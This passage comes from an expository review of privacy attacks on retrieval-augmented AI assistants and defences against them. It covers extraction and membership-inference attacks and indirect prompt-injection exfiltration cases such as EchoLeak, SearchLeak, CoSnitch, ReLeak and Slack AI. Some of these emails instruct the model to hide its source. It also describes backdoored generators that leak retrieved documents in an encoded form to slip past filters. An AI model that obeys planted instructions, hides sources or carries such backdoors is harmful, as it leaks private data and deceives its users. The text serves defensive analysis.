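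With the guard in place, the attacker recovered 3.3 percent of the facts after one query, 5.0 percent after two and 48.3 percent after three. A researcher who stopped after one or two queries would have concluded that the guard worked. The jump after the third query suggests that one kind of follow-up question extracted most of the facts, so each further query would not necessarily add as much.

Some of the recovered facts may have come from the language model's training rather than from the documents. The attacker recovered 62.7 percent of the facts in the Wikipedia articles but only 24.4 percent of those in the scientific papers, and language models are trained on much of Wikipedia. The result for the scientific papers is probably a better guide to how much an attacker could extract from a company's private files.

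Liu and colleagues also asked people to judge answers from a separate set of attacks. The guard reduced the share of answers that revealed a substantial part of the document from 66.7 to 38.9 percent for Phi-4-14B and from 33.3 percent to zero for Qwen3-8B. These figures are each based on 18 answers, but they show that the guard's effectiveness depends on the model and the attack. In tests on four models, the guard changed between 7 and 17 percent of ordinary answers and barely reduced their accuracy. A company has good reason to use such a guard against copying, as long as it does not rely on the guard to keep facts secret.

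### Copying by people who may read the documents

In the same test, adding a permission filter to the guard more than halved the number of recovered facts. It did not stop the leak, partly because the assistant was allowed to use some documents to answer questions but not to quote them. Many real services work this way. Subscribers to a legal database, for example, may look up any entry but not copy the whole collection. A purchasing employee who is about to join a competitor and is allowed to read every supplier contract could have the assistant reproduce them one by one.

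Permission checks can't detect this because each question is legitimate on its own, so the company has to look at the pattern over time. In another part of their test, Liu and colleagues had an attacker request a document in pieces over four turns. Without the guard, Qwen3-8B copied 39 documents and Phi-4-14B copied 52. The guard, which checked each answer separately, missed one of the 39 and four of the 52. A version that checked all the answers in the conversation together missed none. A company could also count how many different chunks each user receives in a month. However, an employee who reads contracts all day would also reach a high count, and several users could keep their counts low by dividing the requests between them.

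Researchers have rarely studied attackers who are authorised users or who adapt their queries to earlier answers. Of the 118 defence studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, only 16 considered an attacker who was an authorised user. Fifty-one allowed the attacker a single query, 25 allowed none, and only 11 allowed several queries, each adapted to the earlier answers. Yet 108 of the 118 studies reported that their defence improved protection.

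That success rate is weak evidence about extraction, since only 14 of the studies mainly measured whether protected text or personal details appeared in the assistant's answers. An adaptive attacker recovered protected information despite the defence in five of these 14, compared with one of the 26 studies that mainly measured whether a system blocked access. Most studies also used public question sets, which contain few secrets. Thirty-five used Natural Questions, which is based on Wikipedia, and 12 used the Enron emails.

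In nearly all the studies, the people who invented a defence also chose and ran the attacks against it. The same is true of RAG-CT, which appeared after the review's search ended in July 2026. RAG-Thief and Pirates of the RAG adapt to the assistant's answers, but their designers did not know that a detector would measure the gap between the two best matches. An attacker who did know could try adding a second subject to each question, so that no single record stands out.

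## Finding out whether a document is in the corpus

Some attackers already have a document and only want to know whether it is in the corpus. If someone with a copy of a patient's discharge letter finds that it is in an addiction clinic's corpus, they learn that the patient has probably sought treatment there. A depot manager who has seen a draft complaint could find out whether the driver ever sent it to HR. A competitor with a leaked draft contract could find out whether a particular bank is working on the deal. Arzanipour and colleagues give similar examples, including a search for one firm's confidential audit reports.

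Membership inference means finding out whether a particular document is in the corpus. A filter that removes copied text does not prevent it, because an answer can reveal that a document is there without quoting it. The attackers in this section see only the assistant's answers, unlike the database host described earlier, who could tell from the vectors which documents share an access policy.

### A guessing game

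Arzanipour and colleagues define the attack as a game. A referee flips a fair coin, then picks a document $d$ from inside the corpus if it lands heads and from outside if it lands tails. The attacker knows $d$, queries the assistant, reads the answer and guesses how the coin landed. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of documents inside the corpus that the attacker correctly identifies as members. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of outside documents that the attacker wrongly identifies as members. The attacker's advantage over guessing is

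$$\text{advantage}=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}=2\Pr[\text{correct guess}]-1$$

Because this version compares different documents, the attacker may be able to tell them apart without querying the system. If the corpus held only recent letters, for example, the date on $d$ could be enough for a good guess. A stricter game, where differential privacy limits the attacker's advantage, keeps $d$ the same and compares the corpus with and without it. Most experiments avoid the problem by randomly splitting one collection into documents that go in the corpus and documents that stay out.

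Many attacks give each document a score and classify it as a member if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers often summarise the performance of such attacks by the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Direct questions, similar answers and missing words

In the simplest attack, the attacker quotes the document and asks the system whether it appears in the retrieved text. Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen tested this in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024), using 10,000 medical questions and 10,000 Enron emails, with 8,000 of each in the corpus. Across three open models, asking one question per document identified 42 to 100 percent of the documents in the corpus, but also wrongly flagged 10 to 61 percent of those outside it. These are the best results from five wordings of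 the question. The search retrieved more than 95 percent of the documents in the corpus, so failed retrieval was rarely the reason the attack missed one.

*Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2024) points out a weakness of the direct question. The question puts the document into the prompt, so the generator may receive the text whether or not the search found it. In the paper's test with GPT-4o-mini, the direct question had an AUC of 0.49 to 0.52.

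*Generating Is Believing* (2024) uses similarity as the signal instead. The attacker sends the first half of the document and measures how closely the answer matches the original. But an answer on the same subject can resemble the document even if the assistant has never retrieved it, and Liu, Zhang and Long measured an AUC of only 0.46 to 0.67 for this signal. In an example from a later paper, the assistant replied that the retrieved excerpts lacked the necessary detail, but the reply's similarity to the document was still 0.72, enough to count as evidence of membership.

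Liu, Zhang and Long test whether a document is in the corpus by hiding some of its words and asking the assistant to fill them in. They divide the document into 5 to 20 equal parts, use a small language model to find the word in each part that is hardest to predict from the preceding text, and hide that word. If the assistant restores more than a set share of the hidden words, often about half, they conclude that the document is in the corpus. On medical conversations, the assistant restored about 90 percent of the hidden words when the document was in the corpus and 20 percent when it was not. The attack's AUC was 0.86 to 0.90 on three collections.

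### Questions that only the document answers

A request to fill in numbered gaps is easy to recognise. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead used questions that an ordinary user might ask. Each question names the document's subject, which helps the search find the document, and then asks about a detail. For the driver's complaint, the attacker might ask whether the driver had reported a broken tail lift before the accident.

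A language model writes 30 yes-or-no questions from the document, and another model, with the document in front of it, supplies the right answers $g_i$. The attacker compares them with the assistant's answers $r_i$:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathbf{1}[r_i=g_i]-\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[r_i=\text{don't know}]\big)$$

Each $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The penalty $\lambda$ is included because assistants often say they don't know when the document is missing. The attack cost less than two cents per document. A GPT-4o classifier flagged 1.2 percent of the questions as suspicious, compared with 93 percent of the requests to fill in masked words.

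Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, got similar results with five open questions. They split each answer into single claims and used a language model to judge whether the document implied each one. An answer counted as evidence of membership if the document implied at least one of its claims, and an admission of ignorance counted as evidence against. This method can catch a rewording that a similarity measure might miss, such as "1 g per day" for "500 mg twice daily". When they switched off retrieval, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.52, so the signal came from the retrieved documents.

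| Signal | Questions per document | Members found | Non-members wrongly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1 | 42–100% | 10–61% |
| Similarity of the answer | 1 | 2–28% | 1% |
| Masked words | 1 | 14–80% | 1% |
| Yes-or-no questions about details | 30 | 26–91% | 1% |
| Open questions about details | 5 | 31–91% | 1% |

The first row comes from tests by Anderson and colleagues. Naseh and colleagues measured the next three on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of three collections of scientific and medical papers. Nguyen and colleagues measured the last on the same collections, but with a different retriever and without the query rewriting that Naseh and colleagues used. The main gain of the 2026 attack is therefore fewer questions rather than fewer mistakes.

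### What a positive result is worth

Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 letters and 100 of them, or 1 percent, are in the corpus. An attack with a true-positive rate of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent correctly identifies 80 members. It also wrongly identifies 495 of the 9,900 other letters. Only 80 of the 575 positive results are right, or about 14 percent. If $\pi$ is the share of candidates that are members, the general formula is

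$$\Pr(\text{member}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Average accuracy does not show this problem. An attack that found 76 percent of members with a 1 percent false positive rate would have the same advantage (0.75) and the same accuracy on a balanced test (87.5 percent), but 43 percent of its positive results would be right instead of 14 percent.

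Nguyen and colleagues found a real example when they limited the yes-or-no attack to five questions. On one collection its AUC was 0.92, yet it identified no members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. A likely reason is that random guessing gets all five questions right about 3 percent of the time. If more than 1 percent of non-members get a perfect score, even a threshold that requires a perfect score produces too many false positives.

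Precision, the share of positive results that are right, can instead make a test look better than it is. Liu, Zhang and Long report a precision of 80 to 82 percent for the direct question, although its AUC was at chance level. They describe a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, but most of their results fit a set in which about four fifths were members. In such a set, answering "yes" every time would also give a precision of about 80 percent.

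A low base rate protects a corpus mainly against people who test many documents with little reason to think any of them is in it. The depot manager may already think there is a 50 percent chance that the driver sent the complaint. With the same 80 percent detection rate and 5 percent false positive rate, a positive result would raise that probability to 94 percent.

### Drafts, templates and paraphrases

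Near-duplicates are a common cause of false positives. If the corpus contains last year's haulage contract but not this year's, the assistant may still correctly answer most questions about this year's. Naseh and colleagues found that once the embedding similarity between a non-member and a document in the corpus exceeded about 0.9, the non-member's score rose with the similarity. They removed near-identical copies of the non-members from the collections before the test. A company's files are full of drafts, templates and forwarded emails, so the false-positive rate there could be much higher.

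Asking more questions does not necessarily help. Nguyen and colleagues justify counting the supportive answers with a theorem that assumes the answers are independent once membership is fixed. Suppose an answer supports membership 80 percent of the time for a member and 20 percent of the time for a non-member. Each supportive answer multiplies the odds of membership by 80/20, or 4, and each unsupportive answer divides them by 4. Five supportive answers out of five multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises a probability of 1 percent to 91 percent. But if last year's contract contains the same clauses, it may produce all five answers, in which case they are hardly better evidence than one.

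The generator also causes false positives because it can answer some questions from its own knowledge. This probably happens more often with published research, which the experiments used, than with private letters. The errors measured on research papers could therefore be too high, although the missing duplicates could also make them too low.

A near-duplicate can cause a false positive, but whether that matters depends on what the attacker wants to know. If a depot manager tests for a driver's draft complaint and the HR corpus holds only a revised version, a positive result is technically false, but the manager has still learned that the driver complained. A publisher trying to prove that someone copied a particular edition would make a false accusation if the corpus held only a similar book.

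### Hiding the signal

A working permission filter stops the attack by users who are not allowed to read the document, because the generator never receives it. The problem remains for assistants that are allowed to use documents to answer questions but should not reveal which documents they have.

Anderson and colleagues told the generator to refuse questions about whether a text was in its context. In every test, this reduced the number of members found, but on the Enron emails it also made the remaining positive results more likely to be correct. The last column gives the result of the formula above for a base rate of 1 percent.

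| Generator | Members found, before → after | Non-members wrongly identified, before → after | Positive results that are right, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 100% → 77% | 56% → 4% | 2% → 16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78% → 42% | 30% → 4% | 3% → 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 61% → 52% | 17% → 6% | 3% → 8% |

The instruction helped the attacker against Flan-UL2, raising the attacker's advantage from 0.44 to 0.73. A stronger version for Llama, which also moved the retrieved documents into the system instructions, cut both rates to 1 percent. However, an attacker who could see the probabilities behind the model's answers then found 49 percent of members with no false positives, up from 28 percent before the defence.

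Rewording each question before the search has had mixed results. The attack in *DCMI* (2025) compares the answers to an original statement and a slightly altered one, and the paper reports that rewording reduced the attack's AUC to about 0.5. In a different setup, Nguyen and colleagues measured 0.84 to 0.91 for the same attack with rewording. Their open questions scored 0.85 to 0.98, which is unsurprising because a good rewording keeps the meaning those questions depend on.

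*Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, by Choi, Park and colleagues, introduces Mirabel, which detects questions that are unusually similar to just one document. A company can then block the question or keep that document out of the prompt. RAG-CT, described in the previous section, uses a similar signal against extraction. Nguyen and colleagues tested Mirabel and a GPT-4 classifier on their open questions and on ordinary ones.

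| Collection | Mirabel: attack / ordinary questions flagged | GPT-4: attack / ordinary questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medicine and nutrition) | 74% / 60% | 6% / 3% |
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | 99% / 88% | 26% / 15% |
| TREC-COVID (papers on Covid-19) | 45% / 52% | 6% / 8% |

On TREC-COVID, both detectors flagged ordinary questions more often than attacks. Mirabel's designers reported fewer false alarms on general-knowledge questions. Nguyen and colleagues argue that their test is more realistic because people who use a specialised corpus often ask about a single document. However, they had an interest in showing that their attack evades detection, though the same objection applies to RAG-CT.

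Another proposal, Ensemble Privacy Defense, combines the outputs of a model that has the private knowledge, a model that does not, and a third that judges their answers. But an answer reveals nothing about a document only if the answer would have been the same without that document. Naseh and colleagues see this conflict in any defence, because the assistant would have to answer wrongly about documents it has or correctly about documents it lacks. An assistant that could do the latter would have little need for retrieval.

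### The same test as evidence of copying

Data owners can use membership inference too. A publisher that suspects an AI service of copying its legal database could test the service with its own documents. Both *BudgetLeak* (2025) and Anderson and colleagues mention this use. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists two methods, S-RAG and SMA, that adapt membership inference for privacy audits and for tracing an answer's source.

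The publisher has an advantage over someone interested in a single letter because it can test many documents. If it tested 50 with a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it would expect two or three positives by chance, so 40 positives would be strong evidence that the service had the texts. But the service might have obtained them legally elsewhere. *Towards Copyright Protection for Knowledge Bases of Retrieval-augmented Language Models via Reasoning* (2025) raises another objection, that a document that is not in the corpus can appear to be there because the generator saw it in training.

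Planting a watermark before publication avoids much of this doubt. *SentinelRAG* (2026) adds documents with invented facts, such as the medical uses of a drug that does not exist, and uses a secret key to choose which ones to plant. The owner later asks the suspected service about these facts and tests whether it confirms them more often than chance would explain. If a service without the corpus had an independent 5 percent chance of confirming each fact, it would confirm four out of four about six times in a million. The owner's customers may also retrieve the false facts, which is a serious risk in a medical database. *Who Stole Your Data?* (2025) combines a watermark in the facts with one in the wording.

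A service that has copied a database can try to remove the evidence. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, paraphrasing lowered the AUC of one membership audit to 0.80. Adding outside knowledge to the corpus cut the integrity score of RAG-WM, a watermark, from 100 to 47 percent.

Defences against membership inference can also weaken these audits. A company that uses stolen documents could install the same detector as a hospital and also call it a privacy measure. Mirabel might well block a question about an invented drug, because only one document would match it closely. If regulators want both privacy and accountability, they could require the operator to let an authorised auditor search the corpus directly. The operator could still block membership inference through its public answers.

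## Hidden instructions and tampered models that send data out

The attackers in the last two sections had accounts and asked the assistant their own questions. An outsider without an account can instead use indirect prompt injection. The outsider emails hidden instructions to an employee whose mail the company indexes, then waits for the employee to ask the assistant something that retrieves that email.

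### How board minutes can leave in an image

Suppose the haulage firm wants to know whether the company plans to replace it. It sends one of the company's directors a long email about contracts and deliveries, with an instruction among the ordinary text.

| Step | What happens | Why the permission check passes |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The connector indexes the email | The email is in the director's own mailbox |
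| Retrieval | The director asks how to end the haulage contract, and the search returns part of the email and the board minutes | The director may read both |
| Generation | The model follows the instruction and puts a sentence from the minutes into the web address of an image | Both chunks are in the prompt as plain text, and no permissions apply there |
| Exit | The director's browser tries to load the image, which sends the address to the haulage firm's server | The check covers what the director may read, not where the text goes |

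Every permission check in this example works correctly. The system checks whether the director may read each chunk, but not whether whoever wrote one chunk may decide what happens to another. The haulage firm has no access to the minutes, so it relies on the director's. Computer scientists call such a system a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone can trick into misusing its authority.

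Besides images, data can leak through a link if the director clicks on it, or through an assistant that can create files, run code or send messages. Willison (2025), a software developer, calls the dangerous combination of private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". By June 2025, Willison had seen this kind of leak in about a dozen products.

### EchoLeak: one email against four safeguards

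Microsoft 365 Copilot had all three ingredients. It searched the user's mail, files and chats; anyone could email the user; and the user's browser loaded images in Copilot's answers. In January 2025, Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, told Microsoft that an attacker could steal data from Copilot with a single email. Microsoft fixed the flaw, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in May, and Aim Labs published its findings in June.

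*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the email got past four safeguards. Microsoft's classifiers, which should keep injected instructions away from the model, let the email through because it was worded for its human recipient and never mentioned AI. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers but missed links written in some less common formats. The browser could load images only from a list of approved sites, which did not include the attacker's server. But the list did include parts of Microsoft Teams, and one Teams service would fetch any address it received, so the browser sent the stolen text to Microsoft's server, which passed it on to the attacker. Finally, the email included an instruction never to refer to it, so Copilot did not name it as a source.

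Ravia calls EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything, though the attack did require the victim to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote one very long email with sections on common subjects such as staff onboarding and leave. Copilot split the email into chunks, so questions on various subjects could retrieve it. Ravia does not report how often this worked, and a real mailbox may contain years of competing messages, so the success rate of a real attack is uncertain.

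The attack could steal anything in the prompt, including earlier turns of the conversation. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Zenity Labs said that researchers had known about the techniques for one to two years.

### SearchLeak and CoSnitch: attacks that start with a link

In 2026, the security firm Varonis published two other flaws that let attackers take private data through Copilot. Both attacks began with a malicious link.

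Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw in the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2026-42824). The attack used a link to a genuine Microsoft page that contained a request to Copilot, which ran as soon as the victim clicked. Copilot treated the request as the user's own, so keeping malicious documents out of the corpus would not have prevented the attack. In the demonstration, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and took the subject line of an email, where many services put login codes.

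Copilot made images in its answers harmless only after it had finished writing, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, which was on the list of permitted sites and whose image search fetches addresses that users supply. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* reports that Microsoft has fixed the flaw and that there were no reports of active exploitation.

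CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, one click could send out data from the conversation and from any email, file and calendar accounts the victim had connected. The researchers worked out the attack largely by asking Copilot why it had refused their earlier requests.

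One part of CoSnitch did use indirect prompt injection. If the victim asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page, the page could plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory, where they remained even after the victim changed their password. The memory works like a small private corpus, and the attack let an outsider write to it. Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in August 2026. Varonis found no evidence of abuse.

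### ReLeak: three more ways out

Cato Networks, another security firm, bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, Aim's research team, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each attack starts with an email that Copilot retrieves when the victim asks an ordinary question, but the three differ in how they send the data out.

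| Way out | How the data leave | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter (CVE-2026-78501) | Copilot runs program code that sends the data straight to an outside server | 17 September 2026 |
| Generated file (CVE-2026-124132) | Copilot saves a document containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's servers follow the link while processing the file | 11 November 2026 |
| Image through Bing (CVE-2026-124115) | The browser loads an image through Bing, which passes the data to the attacker's server | 15 November 2026 |

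Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that with the generated files, Microsoft's servers sent the data one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document. The code interpreter runs code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, is supposed to allow no network traffic in either direction.

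The Bing route that Cato reported between 29 July and 20 August resembles the one in SearchLeak, which Varonis published on 15 June after Microsoft had fixed it. Microsoft had apparently stopped the SearchLeak attack from reaching Bing but had not stopped Bing from passing data on.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's defences against injected instructions blocked none of the three attacks. We don't know how many other attempts they blocked, because researchers publish the attacks that work. Still, a persistent attacker could get through, and persistence now takes little effort. Cato's researchers used AI agents to write the test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt.

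Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published. This is weak evidence that nobody was attacked through the generated files, because Microsoft's servers sent the data, so a victim's own network logs would probably have no record of it.

In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor described the same weakness in Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat service Slack. An attacker with an account in the company's workspace posted an instruction in a public channel. When a colleague asked Slack AI for a password-like key stored in a private channel, the search retrieved both the instruction and the key, and the answer contained a link with the key in its address. The key leaked only if the colleague clicked the link. Slack first replied that members are meant to be able to search public channels, which was true but did not address the leak. It later released a patch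 and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

### Keeping strangers' text out or marking it as data

A company can keep outsiders' text out of the index. If the haulage firm's email is not indexed, no question can retrieve it. This blocks planted documents, but not an attack like SearchLeak, where the instruction arrives in a link. It also makes the assistant much less useful, since the purchasing department needs the suppliers' letters. Even an index of internal documents can contain text that an employee pasted from a website or, as in Slack's case, text from a malicious colleague.

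Classifiers offer a compromise by admitting outside text and rejecting anything that looks like an injected instruction. The Copilot cases provide poor evidence that they work. Ravia explains that realistic training examples are scarce, and that attackers can vary the subject, tone and language almost without limit. Business email also consists largely of requests, so a classifier that blocked every message asking the reader to send something would block much of it.

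Another approach is to help the generator tell instructions from data. Both normally arrive in the prompt as plain text, so the generator has to infer which sentences are instructions. In 2024, Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed spotlighting, which marks the retrieved text, for example by putting a special character between its words, and tells the generator never to obey marked text. In their tests with GPT models, it cut the success rate of injected instructions from more than 50 percent to less than 2 percent.

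That result did not hold up against attackers who knew about the defence. In 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published protections against malicious prompts, including spotlighting, using attacks adapted to each one. Against most of them, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Marking text as data is still worth doing because it takes little effort and stops careless attacks, but the model can always misjudge a well-written message, so a company should not rely on marking to protect confidential documents such as board minutes.

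### Keeping private and untrusted text apart

If the generator never receives the haulage firm's email and the board minutes together, the email cannot make it reveal the minutes. Ravia argues for a rule of this kind, that an email from outside the organisation should not be able to refer to data from inside it, and calls a breach an "LLM scope violation".

To apply the rule, the connector has to record each chunk's source as well as who may read it. The system could then answer a question from outside documents or private ones, but not both. It would also have to apply the rule to earlier turns and stored memories, because a later prompt may include them.

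This is restrictive in practice, because a director who asks whether the haulage firm's latest offer is better than the current contract needs both documents in the same prompt. A milder version would allow the mixture but switch off images, outside links and tools for the rest of the conversation. The director would still get a plain-text answer, but those channels could no longer send the stolen sentence out.

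All the Copilot attacks combined an attacker's text with private data, which is indirect evidence for keeping the two apart. More direct evidence comes from CaMeL, a system for tool-using assistants that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025. It divides the work between two models. One sees the user's request and writes a plan, while the other reads untrusted text but cannot call any tools. Ordinary program code tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before every tool call. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test with these guarantees, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. The guarantees cover actions such as sending an email, but not whether a summary of a malicious document is true.

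### Closing the ways out

Blocking outbound channels works even if the model follows the attacker's instruction, because the text stays in the user's conversation. The strictest version is to show answers as plain text, with no images or links to outside sites. This would have stopped EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the Bing route in ReLeak at the last step. The company loses some convenience, though most questions about contracts can be answered without images.

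A list of permitted sites is a weaker defense, because a permitted site that fetches addresses on request can be used to reach any other site. EchoLeak used Teams this way, and SearchLeak and ReLeak used Bing. An earlier version of EchoLeak used SharePoint, Microsoft's document service, but the victim had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. Varonis therefore advises companies to check their lists for such services. It also recommends cleaning the answer as the browser displays it, because SearchLeak beat a safeguard that ran slightly too late.

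ReLeak's other two attacks sent data out through a background service that processed files and through a sandbox that should have had no network connection, so the browser is not the only place to look. A company that builds its own assistant can strip outside links from generated files and block its servers from connecting to unknown addresses. With a rented assistant, much of this is up to the supplier. Ravia knew of no setting that would have let an administrator prevent EchoLeak.

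Some channels have to stay open. An assistant that writes to suppliers needs to send email, and an injected instruction could change the recipient or add a sentence from the board minutes. A person can approve each message before it is sent, but this protects the company only if the screen shows the exact recipient and text, and the person reads them. People who approve fifty messages a day may stop reading. It is safer to restrict the assistant to known recipients and give it no access to board documents while it writes.

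Of these measures, closing the channels through which data can leave best protects an assistant that only answers questions. For an assistant that acts on its own, separating private text from untrusted text matters more, because the company can't close every channel.

### Models trained to leak on a signal

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the generator before the company installs it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The generator answers questions without the trigger normally, so the company may not notice the backdoor in its tests.

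*Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who can slip examples into the data that someone else uses to fine-tune a model. Each planted example contains some documents, a question and a trigger word, and gives the documents as the correct answer. The model learns to respond to the trigger by repeating whatever documents it has received. The attackers don't need to know anything about the company's corpus or search system, but they must be able to send the assistant questions later.

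The researchers made 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples malicious and tested three open models on four sets of medical questions. They counted an attack as successful if it extracted at least one of the three retrieved documents. The average success rate was 81.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 96.7 percent for Qwen2.5 7B and 94.1 percent for Gemma 2B. In Llama, the backdoor worked more than 98 percent of the time on three question sets but only 30.6 percent of the time on the fourth.

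The effect of a backdoor is clearest in Gemma, because direct requests to repeat the documents succeeded at most 1 percent of the time without one. The backdoor also made Gemma leak more when the trigger was absent. On one question set, the success rates of three such requests rose from 1 percent or less to between 16 and 19 percent. A company could check for this side effect by comparing a supplied model with the original, although a careful attacker could train it away.

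Telling the backdoored Gemma not to repeat its context lowered the attack's success rate only from 97.0 to 94.6 percent. An output filter stopped all word-for-word copying, but when the researchers trained the model to paraphrase the documents instead, the filter lowered the success rate only from 65.4 to 43.0 percent.

### RAGLeak: documents in a code the filter cannot read

Paraphrasing gets past some filters but loses details. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this trade-off by training the generator to write retrieved documents in a reversible code. The coded text shares few words with the originals, so a filter that looks for copied passages finds none. The attacker then decodes the answer with another language model, which can also repair small mistakes.

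Their attacker is more powerful than the one in 2024 because it controls the whole training process. It is either a developer who publishes models for download or a firm that fine-tunes them for customers. By default, 40 percent of the training examples were malicious, far too many to hide in someone else's data. The attacker still has no access to the customer's corpus or search system, so it has to ask the finished assistant questions that include the trigger.

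The researchers fine-tuned three small models on medical conversations, Enron emails and program code, using 10,000 examples from each collection, and tested them on 2,000 others. The system retrieved three documents for each question. They counted an extraction as successful if its ROUGE-L overlap with the retrieved text exceeded 0.5. The numbers in brackets are for the same models without the backdoor.

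| Generator | Medical conversations | Enron emails | Program code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% (0%) | 73% (0%) | 87% (44%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% (0%) | 61% (0%) | 88% (43%) |
| Ministral-3-3B | 91% (1%) | 58% (0%) | 86% (40%) |

The results for code overstate the backdoor's effect. An untampered model already passes the test 40 to 44 percent of the time, presumably because a good answer to a programming question resembles the retrieved code, so the backdoor added 43 to 46 percentage points. The threshold is also lenient enough that an extraction with many gaps can pass. Average overlap was 0.86 to 0.91 for the medical conversations but only 0.63 to 0.68 for the emails, so an attacker would get much of an email but not all of it.

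An output filter stopped every copying and paraphrasing attack in the test but had no effect on RAGLeak. Two other detectors, SelfDefend and CanaryRAG, lowered RAGLeak's success rate by at most 10 percentage points. None of the three checked for coded text. Text in this code does not read like ordinary language, so a simple check for unreadable answers might catch it. An attacker could respond with a code that looks like normal prose, but that might be harder for small models to learn. Chen and colleagues tested only one code and acknowledge that better-adapted detectors might work better.

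Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. The attack's success rate fell by at most 2 percentage points on the medical conversations and remained between 54 and 86 percent on the emails and code. The backdoor would probably survive if a company downloaded a backdoored model and fine-tuned it on its own files.

Neither study shows that such models are in circulation, and the largest generator in either study had 8 billion parameters. The risk is most relevant to companies that download small models, or add-on files that modify them, from public sites. A checksum can confirm that nobody changed a file after its release, but it cannot detect a backdoor that the supplier built in.

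A working permission filter still limits what these attackers can get, because the search gives the generator only text that the attackers are allowed to read. Neither study tested a trigger hidden in an email that the assistant retrieves for a director. If such a trigger worked, the generator would have access to the director's documents, but the attacker would again need a way to get the coded text out.

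## Redaction, synthetic corpora and differential privacy

A document that is never indexed cannot leak from the corpus, whether through an extraction attack, a hidden instruction or a backdoored model. The company can leave out the driver's personnel file, because the purchasing department's assistant works just as well without it. But HR may want an assistant that searches personnel files, and a hospital may want one that draws on past consultations. They can try to remove private details from each document, or limit how much any answer depends on a single document. Unlike permission checks, these measures also apply to people who are allowed to use the whole corpus.

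### Removing names and other details

Redaction usually starts with a program called a named-entity recogniser, which marks names, dates, places and similar details. A second program then deletes them, replaces them with labels or invented details, or makes them vaguer, for example by changing "32 year old" to "a certain age". If the company redacts documents before indexing them, the removed details also stay out of the prompts, the logs and the host's database.

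Zhu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Entities are Created Equal*, checked their recogniser's output by hand and found that it missed some details in unusual positions. Their leakage measurements cover only the details it found, so the true leakage is probably higher.

The text that remains after redaction can also identify someone. Removing a driver's name from a complaint does little if the text still describes the only driver at the depot who came back from parental leave in March. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a man asks a doctor which supplements might help him and his wife conceive. The redacted version hides his age and sex but still reveals that he married three months ago and names the three products he asked about. Zhu and colleagues offer a proof that an attacker cannot tell which of two names a label has replaced. The proof compares texts that are identical apart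 from the name, so it does not cover the case where a colleague recognises the man from the other details.

Redaction also makes documents harder to find. If HR asks about the driver by name and the index contains only "a person", the search has little to match. Bodea and colleagues note in their review that when a search needs personal details, the protection may have to be applied after retrieval.

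### What redaction costs

Zhu and colleagues tried to reduce this cost by redacting only some of the details. Their system gives each detail $e$ a score:

$$\Psi(e)=S_{\text{priv}}(e)-0.5\,S_{\text{retr}}(e)-0.4\,S_{\text{knw}}(e)$$

$S_{\text{priv}}$ measures how much the estimated privacy risk of the whole text falls when the system masks a detail. $S_{\text{retr}}$ is high if the detail's embedding is close to the document's, which suggests that people will search for it. $S_{\text{knw}}$ is high if masking the detail greatly changes the document's embedding. The system redacts every detail whose score exceeds a threshold.

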